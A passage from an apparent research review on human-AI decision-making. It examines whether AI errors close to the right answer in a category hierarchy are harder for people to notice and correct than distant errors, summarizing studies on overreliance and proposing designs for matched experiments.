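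Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate AIs can lead to different team performance. Distance could not explain the differences in their game, which had only two labels, so every error was equally far from the right answer. This suggests that an AI whose only mistake is labeling every female house finch as a purple finch could be fairly safe, because users could learn to double-check the females.

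However, workers could not tell from Marvin's recommendations when he was wrong. When an AI labels a finch a "truck", users can see the error and don't need to predict it. Predictability therefore matters most when errors are hard to recognise, as close errors often are. Little research has examined predictability and ease of recognition together. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper on people's mental models of AI, notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error.

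### Errors that are cheap to check

People can also catch an error they did not predict if checking is easy enough. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of a right answer and accept its recommendation when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

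Participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time. In the first study, of 340 people, those who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. Others also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most effort, but not in the easy or medium ones.

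Further studies changed the effort and the reward:

- When the AI described its route in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted route. They did no better than people who saw no route at all.
- When the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, overreliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.
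- When a right answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent, people accepted fewer wrong exits.

The exits do not form a hierarchy, so none of these changes made an error closer or more distant. They affected only how much effort it took to find an error or the reward for finding one. This is good evidence that overreliance depends on more than distance, although solving a maze is quite different from identifying a bird or a disease.

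Money made more difference in the maze studies than in the Moses illusion, where a bonus barely helped. The tasks and payments were too different for a strict comparison, but the difference is probably because people in the maze studies knew that the AI could be wrong and how to check it, so a reward could persuade them to make the effort. Someone who reads "Moses" without noticing anything odd sees no reason to check. Close errors might leave people unwilling to make the effort to check, or unaware that there is anything to check. Better pay or a clearer display would mainly help people who already know that they should check.

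With the finches, the closer error is also harder to detect. A person can reject "truck" at a glance but may need a field guide and a good view of the bird to reject "purple finch". Other tasks don't always follow this pattern. A proposed solution to an anagram may be only one letter off, but anyone can find the error by comparing the letters. An invented legal citation may be far from any relevant case and still take a lawyer some time to rule out.

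Those who favour close errors have a good reply to both arguments. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' game had to accept or reject the whole recommendation, but a label in a hierarchy can be partly useful. If a correct species also counts as a correct genus, the diatom classifier that learned the higher ranks got the genus right in 98% of images, compared with 90% for the other classifier, which was equally accurate on species. A user could follow the short rule of trusting the genus and checking the species, but this works well only for an AI whose errors are close.

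Vasconcelos and colleagues' results also partly support the argument about severity. If people stop checking when it takes too much effort, many errors will go unchecked, and their severity then matters. Distance also has a practical advantage, because developers can calculate it before anyone uses the system. To know how predictable or easy to check an error is, they need to know what users see and understand. But distance is a useful substitute only if the tree reflects how much harm the errors really do, as the mushroom example shows.

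### Three questions for experiments

The two sides disagree on three questions that experiments can test. One is whether people notice close errors. Those who think close errors do more harm expect people to miss far more of them than of distant ones. Those who think distance is not what matters expect this gap to shrink when close errors follow a simple rule or are easy to check.

Which AI leads to better total scores may depend on the scoring method. In the finch example, people corrected 30 of the 100 distant errors but only 20 of the close ones, so the exact score favours the AI with distant errors. A graded score favours the AI with close errors, because the errors people left uncorrected were nearer to the truth.

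The last question is how errors affect trust. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that was supposed to mark every person near a railway track. They rated it lower when it missed someone, and about 12 points lower still when a human would easily have seen that person. Those who consider close errors less harmful worry that an absurd mistake will likewise lead people to reject good advice. Those who disagree worry more about users who never notice the close errors and go on trusting the AI too much. The ratings can't settle this because they don't show which recommendations people accept afterwards. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) examines reliance directly, including after errors on easy tasks.

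## Experiments that compare close and distant errors at equal accuracy

Answering these questions requires an experiment in which two groups of people see equally accurate AI recommendations, one with errors close to the right answer and the other with distant errors. A search of the published research found no experiment that varied only the distance of the errors, although one may exist. Some similar experiments together include most of what such a test would need.

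### The nearest experiments

Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 people to check a model that sorted animal photos into cats and dogs. Each round showed 15 photos with the model's labels for 18 seconds, and people could change any label to "cat", "dog" or "other". Five of the 15 labels were wrong in every round, so the model was 67% accurate for everyone. The model confused cats with dogs for one group, and labelled squirrels and other small mammals as cats or dogs for the other. Cats and dogs belong to the same order of mammals and squirrels to a different one, so calling a squirrel a cat is the more distant error, but only by one taxonomic rank.

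| Average result | Cats and dogs confused | Other mammals labelled as cats or dogs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected per round, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 | .001 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds | .026 |
| How clear the model's workings seemed, from 1 to 5 | 2.85 | 3.18 | .039 |
| Willingness to rely on the model, from 1 to 7 | 3.51 | 3.60 | .729 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the kind of error had no effect.

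People corrected 91% of the closer errors and 85% of the more distant ones, the opposite of what critics of close errors would expect. But the groups differed in more than error distance, because the errors fell on different photos and one group saw animals that the other never saw. Harris and colleagues also told all participants that the model could not classify other animals, which revealed where the more distant errors would be. Such a warning can change how people use an AI. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera et al. (2023) found that people who read descriptions of an AI's typical failures overrode more of those failures and relied on the AI more elsewhere.

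The model also put a yellow border, meaning low confidence, around every error, so people could find the errors without judging the labels. Harris and colleagues suggest that the group with the more distant errors may have become complacent, but they caution that the difference is small and could be due to chance.

Their count of corrected errors also leaves out correct labels that people changed to wrong ones, which seem to have been common. Participants lost 25 cents for each wrong final label and $1.70 on average, which equals about seven wrong labels over the five rounds. Missed errors account for only about three of those.

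In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned whether each person's one wrong recommendation was a near miss, too broad or irrelevant. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) compared three equally accurate classifiers that differed in which items they got wrong, not in how wrong their labels were. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), the AI was right 75% of the time in every condition, but the researchers varied how they tuned it. How often people agreed with its wrong recommendations still differed between conditions (p = .024), so people can rely differently on equally accurate AIs.

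In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was too harsh for some experts and too lenient for others. They then measured how far the score still was from the correct one after the experts revised it. Repeating this experiment with close and distant wrong scores would almost provide the missing comparison of the two kinds of error at equal accuracy.

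In *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed users about plausible and implausible errors, but the systems differed in accuracy and the study did not count corrections.

### Building a matched comparison

A clean test needs a hierarchy in which every item has both a close and a distant wrong label. Many hierarchies don't meet this condition. Garg and colleagues describe a tree in which most classes have no other class at distance 1, so an experiment using it would have no close error to show for most items. Researchers should also decide which distances count as close and which as distant before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever dividing line gives the clearest difference.

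The next step is to fix the AI's accuracy. The easiest way is to write the recommendations by hand, because a real model is unlikely to make exactly the right number of errors on the right items. With 30 photos and an 80% accurate AI, 24 recommendations are right and six are wrong. Both groups read the same description of the AI and see its errors on the same photos. Only the wrong label changes:

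| Photo | Group with close errors | Group with distant errors |
|---|---|---|
| House finch | Purple finch | Truck |
| Mallard | Black duck | Kettle |
| Beagle | Basset hound | Ladder |
| Three more photos | A close wrong label | A distant wrong label |
| The other 24 photos | The right label | The right label |

If the AI made its errors on the same six photos for everyone, the result could depend on something odd about those photos. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the 30 photos into five sets of six and, in both groups, having the AI make its errors on a different set for each fifth of the participants.

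The errors should also come at the same points in the session, since an early mistake may affect how people treat later advice. For this reason, *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment in which people checked AI suggestions for tables of data, varied whether the first three tables were error-free.

Each person could instead see three close errors and three distant ones. Measuring how often people detect each kind would then take fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. But someone who has just seen a finch labelled "truck" may check a later label of "purple finch" more carefully. Each person would also have only one total score and one opinion of the AI, and researchers couldn't tell which errors produced them. Separate groups are therefore better for studying total scores and trust.

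### Whether people answer before they see the advice

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice shows what the advice changed, but that many real decisions don't include this step and people may stick to their first answer. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, saw signs of people sticking to their first answers when 201 participants identified 32 plants and animals before and after seeing an AI's suggestions. Participants' confidence before the advice strongly predicted their confidence afterwards (correlation 0.72). An experiment that asks for first answers may therefore underestimate how often people accept close and distant errors in everyday use.

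People's first answers can also bias the comparison. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Like the scheme of von Felten and colleagues, this definition excludes people who already agreed with the advice. If one group sees close errors and the other sees distant ones, it excludes more people from one group than from the other.

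Suppose 100 people in each group look at a house finch. Before any advice, 50 answer "house finch", 30 "purple finch" and 20 "house sparrow". If the AI then recommends "purple finch", 70 people disagree with it, and 50 of them (71%) already had the right answer. If it recommends "truck", all 100 disagree, and 50% already had the right answer. An analysis of only the people who initially disagreed with the AI would make the group with the close error look better at resisting bad advice, because it would leave out the 30 people who had already answered "purple finch" and were most likely to accept the advice.

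*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), a study of 901 people, similarly found that participants more often received advice that contradicted their own view when the decision aid's errors did not resemble human ones.

Researchers can remove the imbalance by comparing people who gave the same first answer, such as "house sparrow". They also need a rule for scoring people who never disagreed with the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives these people a reliance score of 50%. This keeps them in the data but moves a group's average towards 50%, and the group with close errors would probably contain more of these people.

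A third group that works without the AI can replace the first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance from the difference between people with and without advice, relative to how much room there was for change:

acceptance = (share choosing the AI's label with advice − share choosing it without) / (1 − share choosing it without)

If 30% of people choose "purple finch" without help and 65% choose it after the AI recommends it, acceptance is (0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 50%. Without this correction, acceptance would appear to be 65%. The correction matters less for distant errors, because hardly anyone chooses "truck" for a finch without help.

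The third group also shows whether wrong advice leaves people worse off than no advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes this comparison and reports that accuracy on trials with misleading recommendations was 17 percentage points below the baseline in an art task for non-experts and 7 points below it in a dermatology task for professionals.

### How people give their answers

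When people choose from a list, the list can help them spot or correct an error. If the list includes "purple finch" but not "truck", people can reject an AI recommendation of "truck" because it is not an option. Researchers can prevent this by putting the right label, the close wrong label and the distant wrong label on everyone's list, but a subtler problem remains.

Suppose the list is "house finch", "purple finch", "house sparrow", "mallard", "beagle" and "truck", and the person can see only that the photo shows a small bird. Rejecting "truck" leaves three plausible labels, so a guess is right one time in three, while rejecting "purple finch" leaves two, so a guess is right half the time. The short list therefore makes the close error easier to correct, but this advantage almost disappears when there are hundreds of species to choose from.

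In Subramanian and colleagues' study, people chose from six labels for each photo, the five that the AI rated most likely and one that the researchers added. The added label was the right answer if it was not among the AI's five, and otherwise another similar but wrong label. People saw the same six labels when they gave their first answer, so the AI had already narrowed their choice before they saw which label it favoured. This design suited a study of uncertainty information, but in a comparison of close and distant errors it would make the difference between unaided and aided answers less clear.

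Free choice has a drawback, because participants must do extra work to supply an answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants only had to flag an AI error, while others also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The extra work could affect close and distant errors differently, because a person can reject a distant error such as "truck" immediately but may have to look through a field guide to find the correct answer.

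One compromise is a searchable hierarchy, which participants in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) used to label images. Some clicked on a label the AI had predicted and searched upwards from there. Such an interface would suit a test of the correction argument, because a prediction of "purple finch" would take a person straight to the right branch. But the result might not apply to a tool that offers only a text box.

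### Feedback and scoring

Feedback affects whether two equally accurate AIs also seem equally accurate. Without it, people learn only about the errors they notice. Someone who notices all six distant errors in 30 photos will think the AI is 80% accurate, while someone who notices only two of six close errors will think it is 93% accurate. If the experiment shows the right answer after every photo, both people will know about all six errors.

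Showing participants the right answers reveals how they respond to errors they know about, while withholding the answers is closer to everyday use, where there may be nobody to point out a mistake. Feedback also lets people learn the AI's habits, which can change their behaviour during the session. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes a way to separate learning from measurement. People first watched an AI succeed or fail on ten tasks and saw a summary of its record. They then decided whether to use it for further tasks, and saw the results of those tasks only at the end.

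The way an experiment scores and pays people can also affect how many close errors they accept. Guo and colleagues treat the scoring rule as part of the decision task, along with the information people receive and the choices they have. If a bonus depends on the exact score, replacing "purple finch" with "house finch" raises the person's reward from 0 to 1. Under the simple graded score, it rises only from 0.75 to 1. A person paid by the graded score has less reason to check a close error, and may accept more of them for that reason alone. Researchers should tell people which rule determines their pay, and record every final label in order to calculate both scores.

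### Confounds

Even when accuracy is matched, a difference between close and distant errors can have other explanations, the most obvious being item difficulty. A real AI may make its close errors on photos of similar species, which people also find hard, and its distant errors on photos that people find easy. People would then miss more of the close errors even if how far the wrong label was from the right one had no effect.

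Difficulty also affects what people expect of an AI. In the laboratory experiments of *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people expected ChatGPT to struggle with the maths problems that humans find hard, but its performance did not follow that pattern. An error on an easy photo may therefore change people's opinion of the AI more than an error on a hard one. An experiment can avoid both problems by using the same photos for close and distant errors.

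Visual similarity is harder to deal with, because labels that are close in the hierarchy often belong to things that look alike. If people miss "purple finch" more often than "truck", the reason could be that purple finches look like house finches, and the hierarchy may have nothing to do with it. To separate the two, researchers need wrong labels for which looks and distance do not go together. For a female house finch, which is brown and streaky, they could use these:

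| | Looks similar | Looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 1 | Female purple finch | Male American goldfinch |
| Distance 2 | Female house sparrow | Male mallard |

If people miss both labels in the left column and catch both in the right, appearance explains the result and distance has little additional effect. Participants would need a reference picture of each bird, as in the bird task of *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, because beginners can't tell from a name alone what a bird looks like.

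Whether similarity is a confound depends on the question. A company choosing between two AIs may not care why people miss one AI's errors. But a company that wants to train a model to make closer errors should care, because the hierarchy it uses to define closeness may not match how similar things look.

The AI's stated confidence can also differ between the two kinds of error. A model that gives two finches similar probabilities may show a low confidence figure next to "purple finch", while another model shows a high one next to "truck". In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people misused the AI's advice 41% of the time when the AI was overconfident, compared with 28% when its confidence matched its accuracy. Only about a quarter of those who used the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Researchers could mistake a gap of 13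 percentage points for an effect of distance, so they should either hide the confidence figures or show the same figure for a given photo in both groups.

### Why total scores hide the difference

Even a well-designed experiment can miss a large difference between the effects of close and distant errors if only total scores are compared, because most of an accurate AI's recommendations are right and those are the same for both groups.

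Schoeffer and colleagues note that, in tasks with two possible answers, a final answer is right if the person accepts a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one. With many labels, the person has to correct the wrong one, so the exact score is:

exact score = AI accuracy × share of right recommendations accepted + (1 − AI accuracy) × share of wrong recommendations corrected

This formula ignores the rare case in which a person rejects a right recommendation and still ends up with the right answer.

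With 30 photos and an AI that is 80% accurate, each person meets only six errors. Suppose both groups accept 85% of the right recommendations, but one corrects 60% of the wrong ones and the other 40%. These rates are plausible. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), people judged about 85% of an image classifier's right predictions correctly and roughly 60% of its wrong ones, although they did not have to supply the right label. The two exact scores are:

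- 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%
- 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%

A gap of 20 percentage points in correction becomes a gap of 4 points in the total, or 1.2 photos per person. With a 90% accurate AI, the gap in the total would be only 2 points.

Real experiments show the same dilution. The 17-point loss in the art task of *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* came from only five of the 24 trials. The AI was right in the other 19, so the loss over all trials is 3.6 points. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares four ways of presenting an AI's answers to visual puzzles. The share of the AI's wrong answers that people recovered from ranged from 16.2% to 37.5%, while total accuracy ranged only from 53.5% to 60.5%. The difference in recovery could also be due to chance (p = .055).

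Total accuracy can also hide two effects that cancel out. An 80% accurate AI gives four right recommendations for every wrong one, so a 5-point drop in the acceptance of right recommendations cancels a 20-point improvement in correction. This could easily happen with distant errors if people notice that "truck" is wrong and then start to doubt the AI's good advice as well. In the art task, people who did better under misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right, with a correlation of −0.42. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports almost identical accuracy in three conditions (65.9%, 65.5% and 66.9%). Yet people seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when the AI also showed a predicted outcome, and an opposite effect on accuracy offset this.

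### How many people an experiment needs

Small differences in total scores require large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The standard deviation of total scores, which measures how much they vary between people, was about 8 percentage points in the study by Subramanian and colleagues and 11 in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Correction rates vary more because each person's rate comes from only six errors. The standard deviation of 30 points used for them in the table is a guess.

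| Gap in correction | Gap in exact score, 80% accurate AI | People per group if correction is the outcome | People per group if exact score is the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 points | 36 | 63 to 119 |
| 10 points | 2 points | 142 | 252 to 475 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many participants. Harris and colleagues planned for 128 participants in total, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If the outcome were a total score, that sample could detect a 20-point gap in correction only if scores varied as little as they did in Subramanian and colleagues' study. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* had 577 participants, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If total scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a 3-point difference in total score, or a 15-point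 gap in correction.

A study that finds no significant difference in total scores may therefore fail to rule out a large difference in how often people correct the two kinds of error. Suppose 65 people use each AI, their scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and both groups average exactly 78%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.4 to +3.4 points. If both groups accept right recommendations equally often, their rates of correcting wrong ones could still differ by up to 17 points in either direction. To claim that the two kinds of error do equal harm, researchers would have to decide in advance on the smallest difference that matters and show that the whole interval lies closer to zero than that.

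Adding photos is a safer way to get more data on errors than making the AI less accurate. With 60 photos and 80% accuracy, each person sees 12 errors. The expected gap in the total is still 4 points, but each person's score is less noisy. With 30 photos and 50% accuracy, each person would see 15 errors, and a 20-point gap in correction would move the total by 10 points. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* found that people rely less on an AI after seeing it make more errors, so they might treat a 50%-accurate AI differently from one they would actually use.

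The smaller figure is still the right one for someone who cares only about the average number of right answers. If an AI is 80% accurate, correcting 20 percentage points more of its errors adds only 4 right answers per 100. But that average counts a missed death cap, which is a deadly mushroom, the same as a missed finch. Experiments should therefore report separately how often people accept right recommendations, detect wrong ones and correct them, as well as the total.

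## Whether people notice and correct close errors

People seem to miss close errors more often than distant ones, at least when an AI gives them a single suggestion. The best evidence is an experiment in which people reported illegal posts with an AI's help. They corrected far fewer near misses than out-of-scope errors, but the difference disappeared when the AI gave arguments for and against several options. Other studies give less direct evidence, because their errors differ in size or type rather than in hierarchical distance from the right answer.

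### Reporting illegal posts with an AI's help

EU law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and some reporting forms ask which offence a post commits. Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether AI could help with that choice. Their 450 participants, all in Germany, used an imitation of Facebook's reporting form and could earn a bonus for choosing the right offence. Each saw a feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German law. One illegal post called refugees an infestation, which is incitement to hatred.

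A third of the participants worked without AI. The other 300 had AI help with both illegal posts, and the AI's advice was right for one post and wrong for the other. This gave 300 error trials, one per person, with the kind of error assigned at random.

| Kind of error | Example for a post that incites hatred | Error trials |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Incitement to crime | 104 |
| Too broad | Defamation of religion | 102 |
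| Out of scope | Forgery of data | 94 |

Half of the 300 participants saw one suggested offence highlighted in the form, with a short reason for it. The other half saw arguments for and against several offences, with none highlighted. These arguments could also mislead, because in error trials the wrong offence had stronger supporting arguments than the others. Even so, participants who saw the arguments chose the right offence in 74% of error trials, compared with 46% for those who saw the single suggestion.

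With the single suggestion, the odds of a right answer were 10.34 times as high after an out-of-scope error as after a near miss (95% confidence interval 3.77 to 28.41), and 2.71 times as high after an error that was too broad. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that ten times as many people were right.

Sekwenz and colleagues describe the ratio of 10.34 as independent of the interface. However, their statistical model includes terms for how the interface changes the effect of each kind of error, so 10.34 applies only to the interface with a single suggestion. For the interface with arguments, the ratio is 10.34 multiplied by the relevant term, 0.07. The result is about 0.7, which is too close to 1 to show a difference in either direction.

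Combining these ratios with the overall accuracy gives a rough percentage of right answers for each kind of error, ignoring differences between the legal cases. The researchers report the figure in the last row directly.

| AI's suggestion | Right answers with the single suggestion | Right answers with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Too broad | about 44% | about 78% |
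| Out of scope | about 75% | about 70% |
| Right | 87% | 82% |

When the AI gave a single suggestion, about 77% of final answers were wrong after a near miss and about 25% after an out-of-scope error. This roughly threefold gap is large, but much smaller than the twelvefold gap in the earlier invented example. The comparison is approximate because some people may have rejected the AI's suggestion and then chosen another wrong offence.

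The researchers also scored how far each final answer lay from the right one, from 0 for the right offence to 3 for one that was out of scope. With the single suggestion, final answers tended to be closer to the right one after out-of-scope errors than after near misses (p = .001), even though anyone who accepted an out-of-scope error ended up at distance 3. This is because fewer final answers were wrong after out-of-scope errors. Roughly 25% were wrong, so the average distance would be about 0.75 even if all of them were at distance 3. After near misses, roughly 77% were wrong by at least one step, so the average was at least about 0.77.

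After near misses, people's final answers were also closer to the right offence with the interface that included arguments than with the single suggestion. The odds of a more distant answer were about a fifth as high. After out-of-scope errors, the choice of interface made no clear difference to how close the answers were.

The arguments probably helped because they made people consider the neighbouring offences before choosing one. But many of the other offences had only minimal or placeholder arguments, so the interface may also have narrowed the choice. When the AI was right, the median decision took longer with the arguments (236 seconds) than with the single suggestion (204 seconds). The arguments also did not improve the reasons people wrote for their reports.

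In this study, whether an error counts as close can depend on its direction, unlike distance in a category hierarchy, which the study did not use. Calling incitement to hatred "incitement to crime" counts as a near miss, while the reverse counts as too broad. For posts that sold drugs, the right choice on the form was "something else", and the near misses included forgery of data, which hardly seems close to drug dealing. About a fifth of the people with AI help saw the drug posts. Such arbitrary labels would probably blur the difference between near and distant errors rather than create it.

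Overlap between offences could have created some of it. A post that urges people to burn down an office is public incitement to crime, but a layperson could reasonably call it a breach of the peace, which the study counts as a near miss. Some participants who accepted a near miss may therefore have given a defensible answer. The accuracy analysis compares only the two groups with AI, so it does not show how many people would have confused the same offences without advice.

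### Noticing an error without revising an answer

The illegal-content study did not measure detection and correction separately. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied an AI system of the same name that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They asked people whether they agreed with the AI and also recorded what those people did next.

Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberate errors. These planted scores differed from the AI's original ones by at least two points. The researchers analyzed 26 of them, after removing eight that experts could not fairly judge from the video.

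The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, in the sense that they gave them an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They also wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's accurate scores. Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Gap between the planted score and the AI's original score | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Experts still missed nearly half of the four-point errors, in which the AI gave the lowest score instead of the highest, or the reverse. The gap measures distance from the AI's original score, which could also be wrong. But 92% of the original scores were within one point of the researchers' reference rating, so the gap is a reasonable substitute for distance from the true rating. The percentages are imprecise because only 26 errors were divided among three sizes. The pattern fits the view that people miss smaller errors more often, though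 a five-point scale is not a category hierarchy.

Experts rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% after a planted error in the AI's score and 17% after an accurate score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own rating.

Leaving a rating unchanged can be the right response to an AI error. If an expert gives a video 2 for pacing, sees the AI give it 5 and keeps the 2, she has rejected the error. But her 2 may still be wrong. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' first ratings were off by 0.87 points on average. Detecting an AI error therefore kept people from adopting it but didn't correct errors in their own first ratings.

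Experts also cannot have adopted most of the errors they missed, which limited the harm. They failed to flag 56% of the planted errors but changed only 21% of their ratings. Having already committed to an answer probably helped. Participants in the illegal-content study gave no first answer, which may be one reason near misses did so much damage there. A birding app that shows "purple finch" before the user has thought of a name is more like that study than like EduPanel.

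When experts notice an AI error but don't correct it, an organisation can still use their disagreement with the AI. Dong and colleagues suggest treating it as a signal that the rating needs another look. This works only for the errors that experts flag, which in the study were mostly the larger ones.

### Missing steps are harder to spot than contradictions

Whether people notice an error depends on more than its size. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

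| Explanation | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

People sometimes report errors that aren't there, so the first row is the baseline. A missing step raised the rate at which people reported errors by only 24 percentage points over that baseline, and a contradiction raised it by 54.

Readers can spot a contradiction by seeing that two statements conflict, but to spot a missing step they have to think of something that isn't on the page. Close and distant errors may differ in a similar way. "Truck" conflicts with a photo of a bird, but to notice that "purple finch" is wrong, people have to think of a feature that a purple finch should have and this bird lacks. The comparison is limited because a missing step can hide a large mistake as easily as a small one. Some readers may also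 have thought the step too obvious to mention, rather than overlooked it.

People also noticed fewer errors when the AI's explanation sounded confident (40.5%) than when it was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%). Confident wording, such as calling a bird "definitely" a purple finch, may therefore make a close error slightly harder to catch. An experiment that compares close and distant errors should use the same wording for both.

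An organisation that uses a second AI to check recommendations could miss some of the same errors that its staff miss. The researchers gave the same task to six models that handle pictures and text. Individual models detected 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions.

### When people and AI fail on the same images

The comparisons so far have used errors on similar items, but in practice an AI may also make its errors on the items that people find hardest. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their 198 participants judged whether each photo contained an animal, which can be difficult when the animal is far away or well camouflaged.

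Each person judged 80 photos that the AI had classified with low confidence. The researchers chose them so that the AI was right on half. Without seeing the AI's answer, people were right on 66.3% of the photos that the AI had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

Showing the AI's answer made this worse. When people saw the AI's prediction and no other message, their accuracy on the photos it got wrong fell to 41.9%, 8.7 percentage points lower than with no information from the AI. Correct predictions raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already agreed with most of the AI's correct answers before seeing them, so those answers could change fewer people's minds.

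People also followed the AI more when they were unsure. Seeing its prediction raised their agreement with it by about 12 percentage points when they had low confidence and by less than 5 when they had high confidence. If a model tends to confuse the same species that people do, its close errors will come when people are unsure and so most likely to defer to it.

The task had only two answers, so every error was equally distant, and the result does not show that close errors are inherently harder to notice. The photos were also few and unusually difficult, and the overlap between those that people and AI find hard may be smaller elsewhere, as it was in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. But if people and AI do struggle with the same photos, an experiment that puts close and distant errors on identical photos will understate how often people miss close errors in everyday use.

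*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* supports the same conclusion. People agreed more often with decision aids whose errors resembled human ones, both before and after they saw the advice. They changed their answers more with aids whose errors were unlike human ones, but mainly because those aids contradicted them more often. An AI with human-like errors can therefore do harm by leaving people's existing mistakes uncorrected, even if it changes few answers.

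### Advice that is close to one's own answer

Psychologists have studied how people respond to near and distant advice for much longer than AI has been giving it. In a typical judge-advisor experiment, a person estimates a number, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. Researchers calculate the weight of the advice as:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

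A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. In his studies, Yaniv, of the Hebrew University, found that the weight falls as advice gets further from a person's own opinion. That would suggest that people are most open to advice close to what they already think.

In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) argued that earlier studies had grouped distances too broadly to show how people use advice very close to their own estimates. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated 60 distances between European capitals. A computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's first estimate by 5% to 75%, but the students believed it came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study.

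Students ignored the advice closest to their first estimate about 80% of the time. The weight they gave advice, meaning the fraction of the gap they moved towards it, rose steeply as the advice got further from their estimate, then slowly declined. On the study's fitted curve, the weight was about 0.14 for advice 5% away and roughly a third for advice 50% away. Someone who first guessed 1,000 km would therefore move about 7 km towards advice of 1,050 km, but more than 150 km towards advice of 1,500 km.

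Near advice still made students more confident in the estimates they kept, but advice that differed by more than about 35% to 40% did not. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* likewise reports that when a good advisor largely agrees with someone, the person's best guess and its accuracy hardly change.

These experiments measure how far advice is from the person's own answer, not from the right answer, as hierarchical distance does. The two distances match only if the person was right to begin with. People can also move a numerical estimate partway toward the advice, but there is no such partial adjustment between labels like "house finch" and "truck". So the finding that distant advice shifts estimates more is no reason to expect people to accept distant labels.

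The findings suggest that a close error affects people differently depending on their first answer. Someone who is fairly sure of the right answer, "house finch", may treat the AI's "purple finch" as near enough to agreement, keep their answer and feel more confident in it, in which case the error does no harm. Someone who first thought "purple finch" will take the AI's label as confirmation and have even less reason to check. People without a first answer experience neither effect, and they resemble the participants in the illegal-content study.

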